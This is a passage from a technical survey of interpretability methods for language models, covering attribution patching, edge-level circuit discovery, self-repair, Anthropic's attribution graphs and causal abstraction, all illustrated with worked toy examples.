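Subtracting L(c_base) from both sides leaves the indirect effect on the left, so

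IE(c) ≈ (c_source − c_base) · ∂L/∂c

The gradient comes from the base run. Since c is usually a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Nanda introduced the technique in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he had worked on at Anthropic. It uses an older formula, the gradient times the distance from a baseline, with the source run as the baseline. In the adding network the estimate is exact, because the output follows a straight line.

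A score for a head does not show where the head's influence goes. Since every head and MLP block reads the sum of what earlier parts have added to the residual stream, each earlier component u supplies one term of the sum that reaches a later component v. This term is the connection, or edge, from u to v. To patch the edge, one replaces u's term in the input of v and leaves u's contribution to all other components as it was. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of doing so with edge attribution patching (EAP):

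score(u → v) = (u_source − u_base) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The scores of all edges leaving u add up to u's attribution patching score, because u affects the output only through those edges. The edge scores thus divide u's score among its destinations, much as conductance divided a hidden unit's score among the network's inputs.

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which people had already worked out a circuit by hand. They compared it with ACDC, an automated search that patches edges, measures the effects, and removes edges with little effect. EAP recovered the known circuits better on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third. EAP's advantage on two tasks is odd because it only estimates the effects that ACDC measures. The result also depends on trusting the hand-made circuits, which Syed and colleagues call imperfect.

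### When the slope at one point misleads

Attribution patching fails in the same way as gradient times input when a component is saturated, meaning that the function is flat around the component's current value. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), the smaller of a and 1, and a is 3 on the base input and 0 on the source input. Patching a changes the output by −1, but the slope at a = 3 is 0, so the estimated change is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

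The same function can also make the estimate too large. If a goes from 0 to 3 instead, the slope at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is 3, but the output rises by only 1. Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small model that completes Python docstrings. When they moved the value of an edge gradually from base to source, the measure changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Across all edges, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects and explained only 27% of their variation.

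Saturation is common in attention. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, small changes to the query or key barely affect it, but swapping in a different query or key may move the head's attention to another token. In Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys with large effects but low scores. They recalculate the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two ordinary runs.

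A more general remedy is to average the slope over several points, as in integrated gradients. If we divide the path from 3 to 0 into three equal steps, the slopes of min(a, 1) at the midpoints 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 1/3, so the estimated effect is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is the true effect. The exact match is partly luck, since five steps would give −1.2, but the estimate approaches −1 as the steps get smaller.

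Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply this to edges and call the result EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the source input and the base input in m different proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

score(u → v) = (u_source − u_base) · (1/m) × Σ_k ∂L/∂(input of v) at blend k

Five blends were enough in the experiments. EAP-IG moves the whole input at once, so a component deep in the network may follow a curved path from one value to the other, and an edge's score may not equal the effect of patching that edge alone. A variant that moves each component's own value in a straight line was slower and did about as well.

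The blends also make it possible to use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those in the base run. KL divergence suits any task because it needs no pair of right and wrong answers. On the base run, the divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is also 0 and EAP would score every edge 0. EAP-IG avoids this by taking most of its gradients at points other than the base run.

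Relevance patching (RelP) still uses a single backward pass but changes the rules for calculating it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Several of that method's rules treat part of a non-linear step, such as a head's attention weights, as a constant. For example, at a = 3 the output of min(a, 1) is 1/3 of a. If we hold this factor constant and the source value is 0, the estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is right. But if the source value is 1, the estimate is (1 − 3) × 1/3 ≈ −0.67, while the plain gradient correctly gives 0.

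Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore have to rely on experiments, and the results are encouraging. Their comparison covered only one task, with 100 pairs of sentences about indirect objects, and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP generally agreed better with activation patching than attribution patching did. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

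### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to get a circuit from the scores is to keep the k edges with the largest absolute values. Some components make the correct answer less likely, and using absolute values allows the circuit to include them, as a description of the mechanism should. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search, which adds edges step by step, gives better circuits than simply keeping the top k. They then remove every component left with no incoming or no outgoing edges.

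A circuit is faithful if it can do the task without the rest of the model. To test this, one runs the model on the base input and gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the source run. The input to a component v then becomes

Σ (current value of u, if the edge u → v is in the circuit) + Σ (source value of u, if it is not)

With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary base run, and with none it is the source run. If m is the measure in this mixed run, Hanna and colleagues calculate

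faithfulness = (m − L_source) / (L_base − L_source)

where L_base and L_source are the whole model's results on the two inputs. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the base input, −0.5 on the source input and 2.9 for the circuit. The faithfulness is (2.9 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.85, so the circuit preserves 85% of the difference. Some researchers replace the outside edges with averages or zeros instead, and the same circuit can then get a different score.

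Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that reach 85% with 1–2% of its 32,491 edges. Over six tasks, EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement, where the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with a plural verb such as "are". EAP selected many heads without any input, so removing the unconnected parts left nothing of its circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG gave a high score to an essential edge, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP block. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores passed 0.8.

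Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). The overlap between the two circuits' components was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. These results are a reason to test a circuit's faithfulness directly instead of inferring it from the circuit's overlap with another.

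One can also search for a faithful circuit without scoring edges one at a time. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), every edge gets an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, called a mask, and passes on

z × (base value) + (1 − z) × (source value)

The model's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible to 0. The edges whose masks end up above a threshold, such as 0.5, form the circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) masks components instead of edges, and reports that this gives much smaller circuits at every level of performance than selecting components by gradient scores.

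The two approaches can work in sequence. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first discards edges with low EAP scores and then trains masks on the rest. The cutoff has to be low because some heads that matter in combination have weak individual scores. The paper's example is the S-inhibition heads, which help GPT-2 small avoid repeating the name that has already occurred twice.

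### Components that stand in for each other

Saturation distorts the estimate of a component's effect, but actually patching the component avoids this error. Redundancy makes even actual patching misleading. Suppose the output is max(a, b), with a = b = 1 on the base input and a = b = 0 on the source input. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, so a's indirect effect is 0, and the same holds for b. Setting both to 0 changes the output by −1. A search that patches one component at a time would therefore discard both, even though the output stays at 1 only if at least one is kept.

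Exchanging the two inputs helps in this case. Starting from a = b = 0, restoring either component raises the output to 1, so each has an effect of 1. Researchers call this direction denoising and the original one noising. *What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), for example, defines the indirect effect in the denoising direction. But denoising can miss components that noising detects. If the output is min(a, b), restoring one component alone leaves it at 0, whereas corrupting either one lowers it from 1 to 0.

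Redundancy also weakens the faithfulness test. For max(a, b), a circuit that contains only a is perfectly faithful, because the output is still 1 when b has its source value of 0. A circuit that contains only b is also perfectly faithful. Mask training rewards small circuits, so it will tend to keep one component and drop the other, and the result doesn't show that either would have worked. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit complete if it leaves out no important component. Disabling the same component in the model and in the circuit can reveal missing parts. If a is disabled, the model still outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only a outputs 0. In a large model, it is unclear which of the many possible combinations of components to disable, and Hanna and colleagues did not establish that their own circuits are complete.

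In the max example, the backup is in place before anyone disables the first component. A language model can also compensate while it runs, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers and found that another layer changed its output to make up for the loss. They also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the logit of the token the model ranks highest. Self-repair appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards backups.

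A small network shows how self-repair hides a component's contribution. Let the output be a + b, where b = 1 − a is a later component and a is 1 on the base input. Setting a to 0 raises b from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1 and the total effect is 0. If we hold b at its base value of 0 while we change a, the effect is −1. An analyst who measures only the total effect would conclude that a contributes nothing, even though the whole output comes from a in the base run.

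According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), later components in real models usually restore only part of what a disabled head contributed, and the amount varies greatly from prompt to prompt. Some of this repair comes from the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head's contribution often shortens the final vector, and rescaling then enlarges everything else in it.

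Partial repair also makes gradient estimates less reliable. Suppose a component changes the measure by 10 directly and by −9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the estimate exaggerates the −9 by 11%, the two effects cancel and the component scores about 0. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the layer responsible for the −9, the estimate is about 10, which raises the average. They also recommend checking the estimates by actually patching the highest-scoring components, then patching random groups of the rest to see whether the estimates missed any large effects.

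### How stable circuits are across prompts and tasks

A faithful circuit might still depend on the particular prompts used to find it, or consist of components that the model needs for any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, tested for both problems with EAP-IG and RelP. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores, and they defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

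| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Extra loss of accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent from prompt to prompt, but disabling the circuit for one task did about as much damage to the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task requires. The circuits did matter, since disabling one usually did more damage than disabling a random set of components of the same size and type. Neuron circuits were less consistent across prompts,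 but disabling one mainly damaged its own task.

The choice of method made a surprisingly large difference. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. This is worrying if a circuit is meant to describe how the model does a task, because at least one of the two methods must be leaving out many relevant parts or including many irrelevant ones.

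However, Li and Subramani compare sets of components, not the edges between them. Two tasks could use the same heads and MLP blocks but connect them differently. Hanna and colleagues saw some evidence of this in GPT-2 small, where different tasks often shared only 5–15% of their edges but at least 25% of their components. Circuits of edges may therefore be more specific than sets of components.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares edges without a cutoff. He ranks all the edges by score and calculates how well the rankings for two kinds of problem agree. He did this in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with over 79,000 edges by his count, for additions of two numbers with one to eight digits each. Each pair of lengths is one kind of problem, which makes 64 kinds. If we count rankings with a correlation of at least 0.6 as equivalent, the 64 kinds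 fall into about five families. Problems with a longer first number belong to a different family from problems with a longer second number.

A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a should handle these two families alike. Gemma-2-2B did not, and swapping the two numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20% for some pairs of lengths. The match between circuits and accuracy suggests that the rankings reflect something real about the model. But the number of families depends heavily on the threshold, and at 0.4 there is only one. A correlation over all edges also gives much weight to the order of edges that hardly matter. Hanna and colleagues raise this objection to such measures in general.

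Some of the variation between circuits comes from the choice of source inputs. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose spectral circuit analysis, which finds circuits without source inputs. For each of 100 examples of a task, they write five paraphrases and average the gradients of the model's error with respect to its weights. The paraphrases should have only the task in common, so averaging should partly remove the effects of wording. The researchers then collect the gradients for all heads in a layer (and separately for the MLP weights) and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which these gradients mainly vary. A head scores highly if its weights make up a large part of these directions and the gradients in its layer point the same way across examples.

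The method was used to rank the heads in GPT-2 small for six tasks. When the heads were patched in order, the ranking proved about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, or better. For the indirect-object task, its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that researchers had identified by hand, and so do EAP-IG's. The method needs no source inputs to find a circuit, but testing the ranking by patching does.

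Zhang and colleagues' results across twelve tasks partly match those of Li and Subramani. Nine heads in the first three layers were important for every task. Zhang and colleagues also found late heads with narrow roles, including two that mainly help compare numbers and seven for indirect objects, six of which are in the hand-made circuit. Except for addition, Li and Subramani found little specificity even in components that belonged to only one task's circuit. The results may differ because GPT-2 small is far smaller than any of Li and Subramani's models, or because the sorting procedure uses several thresholds and takes the grouping of related tasks as given.

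### What the edges reveal about composition

A circuit with edges records which parts feed which, so it distinguishes the adding network from its rival, as conductance did. In a transformer, one can also split each head into its query, key and value, as Sun does, so that the edges give some information about how the head uses its input. An edge into a query or key influences which tokens the head attends to, and an edge into a value influences what it copies from them.

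If u1 multiplied x1 and x2 instead of adding them, the circuit would have the same edges. Patching can sometimes distinguish the two. On the input (2, 2, 5, 2), setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 2 if u1 adds and by 4 if it multiplies. But as with integrated gradients, different calculations can produce the same score.

The edges also don't show what information one component passes to another. In the sentence about John and Mary, an edge between two heads might carry the repeated name, the position where it first occurred, or both. If the source sentence changes the name and the position together, the edge gets a high score in all three cases.

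## Tracing intermediate steps with attribution graphs

An edge between two attention heads shows that information passes from one to the other, but not what the information is. An attribution graph uses much smaller parts, called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of Texas. Its edges show how much each feature contributes to the others on one prompt. A reader can therefore follow the intermediate steps from the prompt to the answer, which comes closer to showing composition than any other attribution method does.

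Anthropic presented the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build and test the graphs, mostly using an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model from October 2024.

### Replacing MLP blocks with features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the features of a transcoder instead. A transcoder is a separate network trained to approximate an MLP block's computation by predicting the block's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations from itself. A transcoder usually has many more features than the block has neurons, but training penalises it for activating many at once, so only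 a few are active on any token.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x^ℓ for the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) · a^k

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and replaces the rest with 0. The matrix W_enc determines what each feature responds to, and the W_dec matrices determine what it outputs. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the real MLP output, plus the penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token.

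Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. A prediction error in one layer affects all the layers above it, so the replacement model's output can differ from the original's. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add the difference between each real and predicted MLP output back in as a fixed error term, and they freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values on that prompt. The local replacement model then has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

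### Calculating and pruning the edges

Once attention and rescaling are frozen, only additions and multiplications by constants lie between one feature's output and the next feature's threshold. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is how much the input of t rises for each unit of a_s without passing through other features. This is again a slope times a value, as in gradient times input, but here it is exact because the path is linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, explains that one backward pass from a node gives the weights of all the edges into it.

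The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature, which raises the logit of "Austin", receives 2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature, and 0.5 from an error term. Its input is then 4. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder doesn't model what produces them.

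Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and multiply them along every path to the output. In the example, "Texas" supplies half the input of "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the logit and "Texas" supplies the other 40% directly, the influence of "Texas" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7. With A for the matrix of scaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

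B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, researchers keep only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though hundreds of nodes often remain. They then label features by reading texts that activate them and checking which tokens the features promote, and group features with similar roles into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

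### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence for both in the graph. "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and "capital" features feed "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". The graph also has positive edges directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

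Since these edges belong to the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested them by intervening in Haiku itself. They suppressed a group of features by setting each one to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku output other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

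Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the intermediate step. They identified features for California using the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. On the original Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so the later layers must be able to get from a state to its capital without relying on the city. Some substitutions of places other than US states needed stronger activation, and they suggest that such features fit the circuit less naturally.

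### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues could describe the features for addition more exactly, because they could record each one's activation on all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. Haiku uses several pathways at once to compute 36 + 59. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which feeds a "sum ends in 5" feature. Less precise pathways estimate the size of the answer, for example with a "sum is near 92" feature, and the pathways together produce 95.

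Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "6 + 9" lookup-table features. They are necessary because no feature can recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's input before the threshold is p(a) + q(b), with one contribution from each number. A "sum is 5" feature would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, but

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So the network first needs features for particular combinations, which it can then merge into a feature for the sum.

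To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its original activation. Suppressing a last-digit feature of either number weakened the whole last-digit pathway and left the size estimate mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size features had the opposite effect. These results supported the separation into pathways, but the exact answers are harder to explain. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

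The "6 + 9" feature is also active in text without any visible addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, like the sum of 9 and 9. When Haiku was asked how it had got 95, its explanation did not match the graph. The explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contained the same parallel pathways as before.

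The 10,000 problems were needed to establish how a feature combines its inputs. Suppose "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1 to a later feature. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature needs both inputs, and with a threshold of 0.5, it needs only one. The graph for 36 + 59 has the same two edges in both cases, so that graph alone can't distinguish them. Labels based on example texts alone can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, which would also respond to 7 + 8.

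### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues report several measures of how well the replacement model and the graphs match the original:

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely next token of the replacement model and the original | same for 50% of prompts (18-layer model) |
| Predicted and real MLP outputs | error of about 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Haiku) |
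| Influence of one feature on another in the graph, and the effect of suppressing the first in the original | rank correlation of 0.72, over 20 prompts |
| Effects of the same change in the local replacement model and the original, one layer later | cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) |

The first figure comes from a hard test, which used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Another group's replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). That check used only prompts from the study's own tasks, so it doesn't show that the replacement was better than Anthropic's.

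Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. In one example from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which is good evidence that others can reproduce the construction.

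Similar outputs do not prove that the mechanisms are the same, as with the adding network and its rival. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore objects that the Dallas graph primarily explains the substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might calculate differently from the original model, so they intervene in the original model. The results were reasonably close to the graph's predictions over a few layers, but the discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer.

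Some of the agreement is also built into the experiment. Suppose the graph has edges from A to B, B to C, and C to the output. With attention frozen, suppressing A will almost inevitably reduce B, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. Only the effects on C and the output can really contradict the graph, so the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than the drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas".

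### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they cannot explain why a head attends to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues describe two cases where this makes the graphs "essentially useless". In the first, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the head attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". In the second, a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leads back to the letter B but does not explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

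Error nodes can hide a mechanism in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what led the model to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even if the answer depends on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published cases from these successes.

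Each graph describes a single prompt, and the model may use different features for the same purpose on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They can also calculate connections that are the same for every prompt, but many of these link features that are never active together. To avoid this problem for addition, they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

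People still have to label and group the features, which took a trained person one to two hours for a successful graph, not counting the tests. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate the grouping. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids labels and trains a classifier to predict from a graph's structure whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct. This makes it possible to use many graphs at once but does not explain what any one graph means.

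### Skipped steps and unstable features

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read partly by shortening them. In two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made of the same prompt, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with transcoders that write only to their own layer. The network may actually perform some of the steps that the shorter graph leaves out. Suppose one layer of a network writes x1 + x2 and the next layer doubles that output. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers' outputs exactly with a single feature that writes x1 + x2 to the first and 2(x1 + x2) to the second, but in the replacement model the second layer no longer depends on the first. If we set the first layer's output to 0, the second layer outputs 0 in the original model but still outputs 2(x1 + x2) in the replacement.

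*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known circuit. The transcoders turned a circuit with several steps into a sum of single-step circuits. The penalty for active features can encourage this, since it is lower when one feature replaces two. A LessWrong post on the same project adds preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the risk in 2025, with an example in which a chain of "Copenhagen" features disappeared from the graph.

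The direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" could therefore reflect either a memorised link or a skipped intermediate step. The path through "Texas" is more credible because it appeared even though the method tends to remove such steps, and the substitution confirmed it.

Transcoder features also may not correspond to anything definite in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many features nearly copy single neurons, reading and writing almost the same directions. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Only these features reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, and only these responded to small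 changes in the input as the real MLP did. The other features in an attribution graph may therefore depend partly on chance.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons and corrected their combined output with a trained linear map. The resulting replacement model matched the original's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use such a correction, had found neurons worse by both measures. Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. About 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases had a transcoder feature that responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while almost none had such a neuron. Both researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, so their study is not an independent evaluation, but its results do not particularly favour the company's method.

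Tests on image models suggest that replacing a whole network remains difficult. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed nearly as well as the original when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that replacing 32 MLP blocks in an image generator with transcoders preserved the layout and style of its pictures but lost fine details.

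### Comparing the Texas substitution with an interchange intervention

In an interchange intervention, researchers make the same swap in a network and in a small causal model, then check whether the outputs agree. Replacing Texas with California comes close to this. The causal model would contain a variable for the state and a rule that gives each state's capital. With the Dallas prompt as the base input and the Oakland prompt as the source input, swapping the state in the causal model gives Sacramento, and Haiku gave the same answer.

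However, an interchange intervention copies the value the network actually has on the source input, while Lindsey and colleagues choose how strongly to suppress and activate features. In a related experiment, they replaced features for antonyms with features for synonyms, set to six times their activation on a normal prompt. Ameisen and colleagues think interventions need to be this strong because each one captures only part of the mechanism. This is plausible, but a strong intervention could also overpower a competing mechanism, such as a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The answer "Sacramento" therefore shows that features for the state can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much they normally contribute to it.

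Researchers also choose which layers to intervene on. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped their features before they measured the effects, and the expected answer to the California substitution was obvious beforehand. But they did not formally register their hypotheses or use a blinded comparison.

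They also did not report a success rate for swapping states over a large sample of cities. Their closest result comes from rhyming poems, where Haiku often activates features for a rhyme word before it starts the line. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen later based a study of planned rhymes on two testable conditions. The model must represent the word before producing it, and this representation must affect what the model writes.

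An attribution graph provides a hypothesis that researchers did not have to specify in advance. Ameisen and colleagues point out that causal abstraction typically requires researchers to specify the task, while their transcoder learns its features without such a specification. The Dallas graph suggests a variable for the state and a place in the network to look for it. To test this, one could take many pairs of cities, swap the state features between their prompts at the strength they have on the source prompt, and count how often the model names the capital of the other city's state.

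## Testing a proposed causal structure by swapping representations

Swapping the state between prompts about different cities would test one variable of a proposed explanation. Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a general procedure. A researcher writes a small causal model with named variables, called the high-level model, that might describe what the network computes. An alignment assigns each variable to a place in the network. The researcher then swaps values between inputs in both the model and the network and checks whether their outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues set out the procedure in 2021, building on a mathematical theory of abstraction that Beckers and Halpern published in 2019.

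### Swaps in the adding network

Suppose we know that the adding network gives correct totals, but not how it gets them. We propose this high-level model:

S1 = x1 + x2

S2 = x3 + x4

y = S1 + S2

We align S1 with the hidden unit u1, and S2 with u2. The base input is (3, 4, 5, 2), where S1 and S2 are both 7 and y is 14. The source input is (1, 1, 6, 3), where S1 is 2, S2 is 9 and y is 11.

An interchange intervention on S1 runs the high-level model on the base input but sets S1 to 2, its value on the source input. The model then outputs 2 + 7 = 9. When we make the same swap in the network by patching the activation of u1, the network also outputs 9, as it should if u1 stores x1 + x2. We don't have to interpret the copied value, which matters in a real network, where it would be a vector with hundreds of entries.

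A rival hypothesis has the two places the other way round, so that u1 stores x3 + x4 and u2 stores x1 + x2. It predicts the right total for every input, but the wrong results for the swaps:

| What we copy from the source | Network's output | Predicted if u1 stores x1 + x2 | Predicted if u1 stores x3 + x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| u1 | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| u2 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| u1 and u2 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

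The last row cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, because copying both units replaces everything that affects the output. The network therefore produces the same output as it does for the source input.

Swaps can also distinguish the adding network from the one that pairs x1 with x3 and x2 with x4. On the base input, the latter network's first unit holds 8 and its second holds 6. On the source input, its first unit holds 7. Replacing the 8 with the 7 in the base run gives 7 + 6 = 13, whereas our high-level model predicts 9.

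### When one model abstracts another

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an alignment. An alignment assigns each high-level variable X a set of units in the network, and the sets for different variables may not overlap. It also includes, for each X, a function π_X that translates the values of those units into a value of X. Some units, such as the third unit of the adding network, may belong to no variable.

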